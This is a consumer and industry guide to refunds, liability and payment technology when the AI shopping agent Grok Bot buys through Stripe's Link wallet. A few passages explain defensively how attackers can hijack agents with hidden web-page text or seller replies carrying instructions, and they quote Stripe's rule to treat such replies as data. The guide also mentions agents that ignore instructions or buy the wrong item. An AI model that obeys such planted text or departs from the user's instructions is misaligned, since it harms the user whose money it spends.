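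A sensible order of steps is:

1. Tell the Bot to stop, so that it doesn't try to fix the problem with another purchase.
2. Save the order confirmation, the spend request and the chat with the Bot.
3. Ask the merchant to cancel the order, take the item back or refund the charge.
4. If the merchant refuses, or hasn't replied after 48 hours, ask Link to review the case.
5. If Link refuses or pays only part of the loss, file a dispute with the bank or card company.

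Link won't review a transaction that the user has already disputed with their bank. But a user who waits too long to go to the bank could miss its deadline, which can be shorter than Link's. Link aims to respond within five business days but may need longer if it has to contact the merchant.

To file a request, the user signs in on Link's website and chooses "Contact Support", then "Help with a completed purchase", then "Contact an Agent" (presumably a support worker). Stripe's terms and Link's help page give different labels for the charge on a bank statement, so the user may need to search for both "LNKAGNT*" and "LINK*".

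### What Link refunds

Under the refund rules that Link had in June 2026, a purchase might be eligible if:

- the user paid more than once for the same purchase;
- the user believes the charge is unauthorized or fraudulent;
- the charge came after the user disconnected the agent;
- the charge went through without the user's biometric approval.

The user has 120 days from the completed transaction to ask Link for repayment. Link pays back at most $500 per transaction, or the transaction amount if that is lower. It decides case by case and can refer the user back to the merchant even if the request is eligible.

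Link excludes changes of mind and purchases where the agent chose a product, merchant or option the user didn't intend. This follows from its view that approval covers an amount, not a particular item. Link doesn't list a charge above the approved amount as an eligible case, but it tells users to contact support if one occurs.

In November, Link's FAQ still referred users to its refund policy but didn't repeat the limits, so users may want to check them before making a claim. The policy's $500 cap could cover any purchase in full when spend requests had the same maximum, but it no longer can. If the $12,600 Black Friday purchase had gone through twice, the policy would have left $12,100 of the second charge uncovered.

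### Insurance on some purchases

Link also offers free insurance on some purchases. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), in effect since 8 September, limits the coverage to US residents and eligible merchants. One insurer covers physical goods, another covers digital subscriptions, and a third company, Cover Genius, handles claims. Stripe owes the user nothing if an insurer refuses to pay.

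Link's protections cover damage, loss and theft up to $500, according to *What’s covered with protections?*, and Link emails the buyer after the purchase to confirm which protections apply. *When does my protection start and end?* lists a 90-day period for that cover, price protection and no-fee returns.

Purchases through Meta's agent Muse have their own coverage terms. Stripe doesn't mention Grok Bot, so Grok Bot users may fall under the general terms or have no cover. The confirmation email is the best guide to which applies. The insurance on a user's own credit card may not help, because Stripe warns that the card's benefits and rewards don't apply when Link creates a separate card for a purchase.

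Deleting a Link account after a bad purchase ends the insurance immediately, except for claims already started. Disconnecting Grok Bot is enough to stop it from making more purchases.

### How a refund travels through a used card

A merchant normally refunds the card used for the purchase. Here that is a single-use card, which can still receive a refund even though it no longer works for purchases. Link may then need to pass the money on to the funding method.

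The merchant can therefore have a record of a completed refund before the money appears in the user's bank account. The user should ask the merchant for the date, amount and reference number of the refund, and send these details to Link Support if the money doesn't arrive.

Users may be confused if a shop asks for the last four digits of the card, because the digits on their own card won't match those of the single-use card. The order number is a better way to identify the purchase.

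If the merchant deducts a restocking fee, the user gets back only what the merchant refunded. Link doesn't make up the difference.

### A duplicate charge of $800

If the Bot buys an $800 laptop and the user's bank shows two $800 charges, one may be only the reservation from the approval. The user should check whether both charges are final before asking for a refund.

The user can next check how many laptop orders the shop has. If there are two, the Bot probably made two spend requests and the user approved both. Link could treat the second laptop as an unintended purchase, which its policy excludes. The user would then have to cancel that order or return the laptop.

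If there is one order and both charges are final, the merchant may be able to refund the full $800. If it won't, the case is eligible under Link's policy, but Link pays at most $500, which leaves $300 to claim from the bank. The user should tell the bank about Link's refund to avoid claiming the same money twice.

Stripe has a separate error procedure for US consumers that has no $500 limit, so it may offer a way around the cap. It covers cases where "the incorrect amount is debited" from a Link account, which arguably include duplicate charges. The user must report the error within 60 days of its appearing in their transaction history, and Stripe then has 10 business days to decide whether an error occurred. A user with a large duplicate charge should therefore request both error resolution and a refund well before the 120 days are up.

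### The wrong shoes for the approved amount

Suppose the Bot buys the ordinary trail running shoes instead of the waterproof ones, for the $131 the user approved. Link's policy excludes this purchase because nothing went wrong with the payment.

The shop may take the shoes back anyway. If it keeps the $11 shipping charge and deducts $8 for the return label, the user gets $112 back and loses $19. If the sale was final, the user could lose the whole $131.

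A bank dispute is unlikely to help, since the shop delivered what the Bot ordered. But if the order confirmation listed the waterproof version, the shop would have sent the wrong item and should correct its mistake.

If the purchase has insurance, the no-fee returns benefit might cover the $8. A refund guarantee may also apply. Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists exclusions such as defective items, jewelry, used goods and custom orders, none of which describes new running shoes in the wrong version. The remaining loss comes from the Bot's mistake, which Link tells users to take up with the agent's platform.

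### A charge after disconnecting

If a user disconnects Grok Bot on Monday and a $60 charge appears on Thursday, the refund depends on whether the user approved the purchase before disconnecting. Link's refund policy covers charges made after disconnecting, and $60 is well under the cap, but Stripe's terms exclude transactions the user had already approved.

If the Bot placed the order on Sunday and the shop collected the money when it shipped on Thursday, the charge is probably valid. The user can ask the shop to cancel the order or accept a return. If the Bot placed the order on Tuesday, or no order exists, the user has a good claim for the full $60. A screenshot showing when they disconnected would support that claim.

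If the $60 is a subscription renewal, the user also has to cancel with the seller. Stripe doesn't refund unused subscriptions unless the law requires it.

### What Stripe's terms make the user responsible for

Stripe's US consumer terms of July 2026 treat anything a connected agent buys as the user's own purchase, even if the agent ignored its instructions or the purchase was caused by a bug, a misunderstanding or a "hallucination". The only exception is a transaction caused by Stripe's own technical failure or error. For example, the user could rely on this exception if Link's system caused the duplicate laptop charge.

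Stripe normally protects US users against the full amount of unauthorized payments from a debit card or bank account in Link, if they report the payments in time. This protection doesn't cover credit cards. The terms also exclude every transaction by an agent the user has connected, so a user can't claim under this protection for something Grok Bot bought without permission.

The exclusion seems to conflict with Link's refund policy, which allows claims for charges the user believes are unauthorized. Most likely, the refund policy covers charges by a thief who uses a leaked card number, while the exclusion applies to purchases by the Bot.

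Users also agree not to share their passkeys or one-time codes directly with an agent. Pasting a Link sign-in code into the chat could weaken a user's later claim.

If a dispute with Stripe escalates, US users have agreed to individual arbitration and can't join a class action. Stripe limits its liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, unless the law gives the consumer more.

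Stripe updated the UK version of the terms on 30 September, adding the same rule on responsibility for agents that pay with Link's prepaid debit card, a different product from the single-use card. Stripe's *What is Onelink?* explains that Onelink is the British name for Link. Grok Bot's purchase feature isn't available in Britain, but the new clause suggests that Stripe doesn't plan to take on more of the risk.

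### What US law adds

Federal law limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards, while Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts.

| | Credit card | Debit card or bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Most the user can owe for unauthorized payments | $50 | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if they report later |
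| If the user doesn't report within 60 days of the statement | The $50 limit still applies | They may owe the full amount of later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |
| Goods that don't arrive as agreed | The user can dispute the charge in writing within 60 days of the statement | Regulation E covers errors in the payment, not problems with the goods |

Stripe's terms don't remove these rights, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, prohibits agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Stripe can decide what its voluntary protection covers, but its definition of an unauthorized transaction doesn't bind the user's bank.

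A credit card is usually the better funding method for a purchase that might go wrong, because the user can dispute problems with the goods as well as the payment. However, the user's bank sees only the charge from Link, which Stripe describes as part of a separate service that lets the agent buy from the merchant. If the goods never arrive, Link might argue that it provided its service by paying the merchant. A bank may or may not accept that argument, so the user should first try to resolve the problem with the merchant.

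The same structure complicates theft claims, because the user approved Link's charge to their own card even though a thief who copies the single-use number has no authority to spend the money. The user should report the theft to both Link and their bank.

### Whether an agent's purchase can be unauthorized

Under both regulations, a claim that a payment was unauthorized depends on whether the person who made it had authority to do so and whether the consumer benefited. A user who connected Grok Bot, approved $131 with a passkey and received a pair of shoes will have trouble showing that the payment was made without authority or that they didn't benefit from it.

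Under the official commentary on Regulation E, if a consumer lends someone a debit card and that person spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A court could treat an AI agent like the borrower, or it could treat the agent as a tool the user made the payment with. The user would bear the loss in both cases.

Stripe's terms also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted. The act allows software to form a contract on a person's behalf even if nobody reviews the transaction. Under the terms, users agree that their agent is an "electronic agent" of this kind and that its purchases legally bind them.

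The user can argue that permission to spend money isn't permission to buy whatever the agent chooses. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. That person has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes. Likewise, a user who asked for waterproof shoes didn't give the Bot permission to buy another kind.

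That argument is fair, but it may not be enough to recover the money. Regulation Z also recognizes "apparent authority", so the payment may count as authorized if the merchant had good reason to think it was. The merchant received an ordinary order with a valid card and had no way to know what the user had told the Bot.

The user's case is better if an attacker takes control of the Bot through a malicious web page and sends the money to a fake shop, because the user receives no benefit and a criminal directed the purchase. Even then, the passkey approval is an obstacle. The strongest case would be a payment the user never approved, which is also one of the cases Link's policy covers.

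Forkast (2026) reported in July that liability for an agent's unauthorized or mistaken purchases remained unresolved, and that there was no regulatory framework for payments that agents initiate. Existing rules apply, but regulators wrote them with people who borrow or steal cards in mind. Under those rules, the user probably bears the loss for an ordinary wrong purchase that they approved. The outcome is much less certain if the agent was hijacked or was spending from a budget approved in advance.

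Better records could help in those cases. PYMNTS describes an open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. For now, a Grok Bot user's best evidence of what they authorized is their instructions in the chat.

### Musk's promise to repay losses

On 15 October 2026, Musk posted that SpaceX would "make you whole" after a mistaken purchase or a leaked card. If the company does, that would fill the largest gap in Link's policy, and the user with the wrong shoes could recover the $19 that the shop didn't refund.

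SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have published matching terms, so it is unclear what counts as a mistake, how long users have to claim or whether there is a maximum. Buying the wrong version of a shoe is clearly a mistake, but paying $15 more than necessary for a suitable pair might not be. There seems to be no public account of a user making a claim or receiving a payment.

A user who wants to claim on Musk's public promise can send SpaceXAI's support team a copy of his post, their original instructions, the order confirmation and proof of what the merchant refunded. A court might hold the company to such a promise, but few people would sue over $19. For an $800 laptop, the shop's return policy is safer to rely on, and the user can read it before approving the purchase.

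## How the feature fits Stripe's payment tools for AI agents

Grok Bot uses Stripe's Link wallet, as do about 200 other agents. Stripe also has tools for companies that want to issue their own cards to agents, and for merchants that want agents to pay without filling in a card form. The single-use card requires the least from the merchant, but Stripe doesn't recommend it for every purchase.

### A shared wallet or a company's own cards

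A company that builds a shopping agent has to decide where the agent's payment cards come from. With Link Agent Wallet, the agent uses the customer's own wallet, and Stripe moves the money. The day after the April launch, Hill said in a talk published by Stripe that developers wanted their agents to buy across the whole internet but didn't want to handle customers' money themselves.

Issuing for agents, the service behind Link's wallet, suits companies that want to run this part themselves. A business applies to Stripe, creates its own virtual cards and decides how customers sign up, where the money comes from and what each card can buy. Hill gives the example of a marketplace that issues cards to its sellers so that the sellers' agents can pay suppliers.

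Suppose a shop has three agents that buy stock, and gives each one a card. In Stripe's sample settings, each card has a limit of $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. The shop can also attach a record to each card with the order number and expected supplier. If Acme Supplies then charges $99, the shop's software can compare the supplier's name with that record before accepting the charge, though the shop has to build this check itself. If a supplier collects too much, the shop can dispute the difference through Stripe within 110 days of the transaction clearing.

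SpaceXAI could presumably have issued Grok Bot cards this way under its own name. It would then have needed its own wallet, sign-up process and approval screen, and it would probably have had to handle the refund requests that now go to Link.

### Three credentials for three kinds of checkout

After the user approves a purchase, Link gives the agent a credential that suits the merchant's checkout.

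| | Single-use card | Link Pay Token | Shared Payment Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any ordinary card form | Supported Stripe checkout pages with Link switched on | Merchant software that accepts the token |
| What the agent does | Types the card details into the form | Puts the token in a hidden field on the page | Sends the token to the merchant's software |
| How Link learns who the merchant is | The agent types a name and web address | From the merchant's Stripe account number | From an identifier that the merchant's software supplies |
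| How long it lasts | Normally 12 hours | Up to 30 minutes | A limited period, with no published standard length |

The card is the default credential, so an agent that doesn't specify one gets a card number. But Stripe tells developers in its checklist to use a Link Pay Token wherever a Stripe checkout supports it.

Shared Payment Tokens have the clearest limits. Stripe says each one can be restricted to a particular seller, amount and time period, so a thief who copied one shouldn't be able to spend it at another shop.

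It is less certain that the card has the same protection. In the April talk, Hill gave the example of an $84.98 flower order and said Link prevents the credential from being used for anything outside the request, including at another merchant. This is Stripe's most direct statement that a merchant lock exists, but its developer documentation doesn't describe one for cards, so users shouldn't rely on it.

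### Buying the shoes with a Link Pay Token

Suppose the shop with the $131 running shoes has a Stripe checkout page that supports Link Pay Tokens. An agent that follows Stripe's instructions would pay like this:

1. The agent searches the page for a block of information that human visitors can't see. The block is often in a frame, which is a smaller page embedded in the shop's own page.
2. It checks that the block has a field for the token, and copies the shop's Stripe account number. If either is missing, it asks Link for a single-use card instead.
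3. It creates a spend request for $131, with the account number in place of the shop's name and web address.
4. The user approves the request, and the agent collects the token.
5. The agent puts the token in the hidden field. The card form disappears, and a saved card with the user's email address takes its place.
6. The agent submits the payment.

The token also supplies the billing and shipping addresses, so the agent has fewer fields to get wrong, though a saved address may be out of date.

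The token leaves less time for interruptions than a card does. If the agent collects it at 3:00 p.m. and the shop then requires a step that only the user can complete, the user has until 3:30 p.m. at the latest. Stripe doesn't specify whether the agent can collect a second token for the same request.

Attackers also use hidden text on web pages to instruct agents, so a fake shop might copy Stripe's block. The copied block would need a Stripe account number. If the fake shop used the real shop's number, the payment should go to the real shop. If it used its own, Link would look up that account's owner instead of relying on the name on the page.

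### Mailing a letter under the Machine Payments Protocol

Some merchants sell through an API, an interface that lets other software place orders without a checkout page. The Machine Payments Protocol is a standard way for these merchants to request and receive payment from an agent.

Hill demonstrated a payment of this kind on stage in April. Hill's agent, built with Anthropic's Claude, found a joke about space and put it in a PDF. It then paid a company called PostalForm $3.40 to mail it to Hill's daughter. Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* explains the exchange between the agent and the seller that such a payment involves:

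1. The agent contacts the seller's software and asks for the service.
2. The software replies with code 402, which means "payment required" on the web, and states the price and how to pay.
3. The agent creates a spend request for that price.
4. The user approves it. Hill got a notification on a phone, saw the $3.40, the merchant and the reason, picked a credit card and approved with Face ID.
5. Link gives the agent a Shared Payment Token, and the agent sends it to the seller.
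6. The seller takes the payment and provides the service. In Hill's case, PostalForm confirmed that the letter was on its way.

Stripe's payment command takes the amount and currency from the seller's reply, so the agent doesn't have to work out the price from a web page and can't mistakenly ask for $1.31 when the shoes cost $131. The agent also has no card form to fill in.

The seller's reply could contain instructions meant to mislead the agent, so Stripe tells developers to treat the reply as data and not follow any instructions in it. Each token works once, so if a payment fails, the agent needs a new spend request and the user has to approve again. Some sellers use the protocol but don't accept Stripe's tokens. These sellers won't take a card number either, so the agent has to stop.

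Stripe promotes this payment method for software, data and services, but Shared Payment Tokens can also be used to buy physical goods. Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* describes a design for a smart fridge that shops for a household. The household decides what the fridge may buy, and the fridge pays with the tokens. Link is optional in that design, but it can handle the tokens for the agent.

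SpaceXAI hasn't documented whether Grok Bot can pay with a Shared Payment Token. A user who asks it to buy running shoes probably won't need one, since most shops that sell them have an ordinary checkout page.

### Checkout pages that agents can use

WebMCP lets a web page offer agents a set of defined actions. Without it, an agent has to find the right button, work out which box takes the postal code and notice when something changes. Stripe has built WebMCP into Checkout, its ready-made payment page, and Mecozzi and Kaliski described the work on Stripe's engineering blog on 22 September 2026.

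Stripe advertises "39% faster checkout" for agents that use WebMCP on these pages, but doesn't give the original time or the number of purchases it measured. A two-minute checkout would take about 73 seconds if the figure means 39% less time, or 86 seconds if it means 39% more speed. Either would be a real improvement for the agent, but the user might not notice, because they may well spend longer reading the approval request.

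Stripe also says that agents avoid a CAPTCHA 98% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often purchases succeed, because the bank can still decline the payment or the agent can buy the wrong size.

Merchants want to sell to AI agents but not to fraudulent bots, and the two can look alike. Stripe offers merchants Radar, a fraud-detection system that can evaluate signs such as how often an agent buys and how it behaves. Merchants who use these tools keep control of prices, delivery, tax and refunds.

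After a purchase attempt, an agent can also report to Stripe whether the shop confirmed the order, something blocked the purchase or the agent gave up. It can attach a step-by-step account of what it did on the page, with the buyer's personal data removed. Reporting is optional, and Stripe uses the reports to find checkouts that don't work for agents.

A merchant can also sell inside an AI app, so the agent doesn't have to visit the merchant's website. Stripe's Agentic Commerce Suite lets shops on platforms such as Wix, BigCommerce and WooCommerce do this. In April, Stripe announced a partnership with Google for sales inside the Gemini app and AI Mode, part of Google's search engine. Grok Bot instead goes to the shop's website.

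### How Grok Bot compares with Muse

At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Meta's personal agent, Muse, checks out directly with the payment method the user has saved in Link. Elsewhere, it pays with a single-use card that Stripe issues through Link.

Grok Bot isn't known to buy directly from Stripe's checkout pages. Stripe names Muse and Instinct, another AI assistant, as examples of agents that can, but doesn't mention Grok Bot. The omission is only weak evidence that Grok Bot can't, because the list isn't complete and Stripe documents Link Pay Tokens for any agent connected to the wallet. Grok Bot's August changelog mentions virtual cards, which fits a card-only feature but doesn't rule out direct payment.

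A user can tell whether the Bot is paying with a single-use card or a Link Pay Token by watching its computer during a purchase. If the Bot types a card number into the form, it is using a single-use card. If the form disappears and a saved card with the user's email address appears, it has probably used a Link Pay Token.

The difference matters most at shops that accept Link. At other shops, Muse and Grok Bot should have about the same trouble with logins, CAPTCHAs and confusing forms, because both have to get through the shop's own checkout with a card number.

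The companies also make money differently. According to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), Muse is free, and Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees from the purchases Muse makes. Grok Bot users pay for a subscription. A company that earns money from each sale has more reason to want its agent to buy, though nothing suggests that Muse pushes people to buy.

### How much people buy through agents

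Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* on 18 October that Link had about 200 agents, up from about 70 in September. They include Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and work assistants such as Skydive and Town. Anthropic and OpenAI also use Link, but not yet for purchases by agents.

That count doesn't measure how many people shop this way, because an agent with a million users counts the same as one with fifty. Link's total of 300 million users doesn't either, because it includes everyone who uses Link for their own shopping at businesses such as Airbnb and Uber.

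Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, published growth figures on 28 November, the day after Black Friday. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, reported these increases:

| Black Friday compared with | Spending through agents | Number of purchases | Number of shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous Friday, 20 November | Up 95% | Up 71% | Up 49% |
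| The previous record day, 25 November | Up 36% | Up 32% | Not reported |

The average purchase was about 14% larger than on the previous Friday, and each shopper made about 15% more purchases. More than half of the growth therefore came from additional shoppers, and a third of the people who used an agent that day had never used one before. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because people buy more of almost everything on Black Friday.

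Despite the 95% increase, the volume was small. Landymore, citing The New York Times, reported that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier, in 2025.

Stripe's data can't cover all agent shopping. If Grok Bot orders from a shop that already has the user's card and doesn't use Stripe, Stripe has no record of the purchase. The figures also combine every agent that Stripe can identify, and neither Stripe nor SpaceXAI has published a separate number for Grok Bot.

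Hill told Konrad in October that the volume was "becoming very material", which is hard to reconcile with 0.05%. Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Tedeschi replied that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that people who tried it seemed to come back. Grok Bot's purchase feature was three months old by then, though Link's wallet for agents was seven. It is too early to tell whether Black Friday's first-time users will keep buying this way.

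### Why Stripe's lead worries the card companies

In October 2026, Yang reported for The Information in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe had taken a leading position in how agents pay. The sums may be small, but the card companies are concerned, and Yang linked their concern to the way Stripe carries out many of these purchases.

Stripe still uses the card networks. The single-use card in its documentation is a Visa card, and the user may fund it with a Visa or Mastercard. But Link handles the payment between the user's bank and the shop. If agents become a common way to shop, Stripe would have the clearest view of who bought what, and more say over how approval works. That is probably a large part of the worry, though this is an inference from how the payments work.

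Merchants complain that Stripe's one-time card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. If the fee were one percentage point higher, for example, the shop would pay an extra $1.31 on the $131 shoes. The buyer wouldn't see that charge, but it gives the shop a reason to prefer direct Link payments or to discourage agents. Businesses that use Stripe's Issuing service can create consumer cards as well as commercial ones, so virtual cards don't necessarily cost more to accept.

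The same report says that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers give the agent the card number. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Payments may therefore fail for a Grok Bot user who has saved a Chase credit card in Vault. The same card might work as a funding method in Link, because the agent never enters its number at the shop.

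### Mastercard's and Visa's own schemes

On 17 September, Mastercard launched a virtual card that people can give to an AI agent. The agent can then buy things without asking each time (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can limit the amount, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. A Link budget would need limits like these, which Mastercard has announced in more detail than Link has.

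Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, a record of who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy. In the waterproof shoes example, the record could show that the user never agreed to the ordinary pair. Link's spend request is weaker evidence for a card purchase because the agent writes the description. But Mastercard didn't tell Sataua who would pay if an agent bought something outside its instructions, so the user might not get their money back even with a good record.

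Visa was still deploying its product, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in September. Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide called the competition "a land grab for infrastructure standards" and said that whoever set the standards could keep the business for decades.

Stripe works with Visa and Mastercard on agent payments as well as competing with them. A business that uses Issuing for agents can have either network turn one of its Stripe cards into a token made for agents. Hill wrote in April that Link would soon support such tokens too. Link users could then pay through a card network's scheme without switching wallets.

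### The case for a card that works at existing shops

In the April talk, Hill argued that Link's approach suits consumers, developers and merchants. Consumers want to use the cards they already have and don't want to set up a crypto wallet for an agent. Developers want their agents to buy from the shops people actually use, not only those that support a new protocol. Merchants don't want to rebuild their checkout for each new protocol.

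The argument is convincing for an agent like Grok Bot, because its users can name any product from any shop, and a small shop may never adopt a payment protocol for agents. Earlier attempts to move shopping into AI apps also give some reason for caution. EMARKETER's *Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions* attributes the rollback of Stripe's Instant Checkout to weak consumer interest.

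Approving each purchase also fits what most shoppers want. In a survey for ACI Worldwide that Sataua cites, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions they had set. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent has a $300 purchase ready. Link can offer that choice when the user approves a purchase. Hill, for example, picked a credit card for the $3.40 letter.

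A single-use card makes an agent pay the way a person does, with the same typing and guesswork, and the merchant may pay more for the sale. Stripe therefore advises developers to have agents use a token on Stripe's own checkout pages. Grok Bot would probably do best with Muse's arrangement, which is to pay directly at shops that accept Link and use a single-use card everywhere else.
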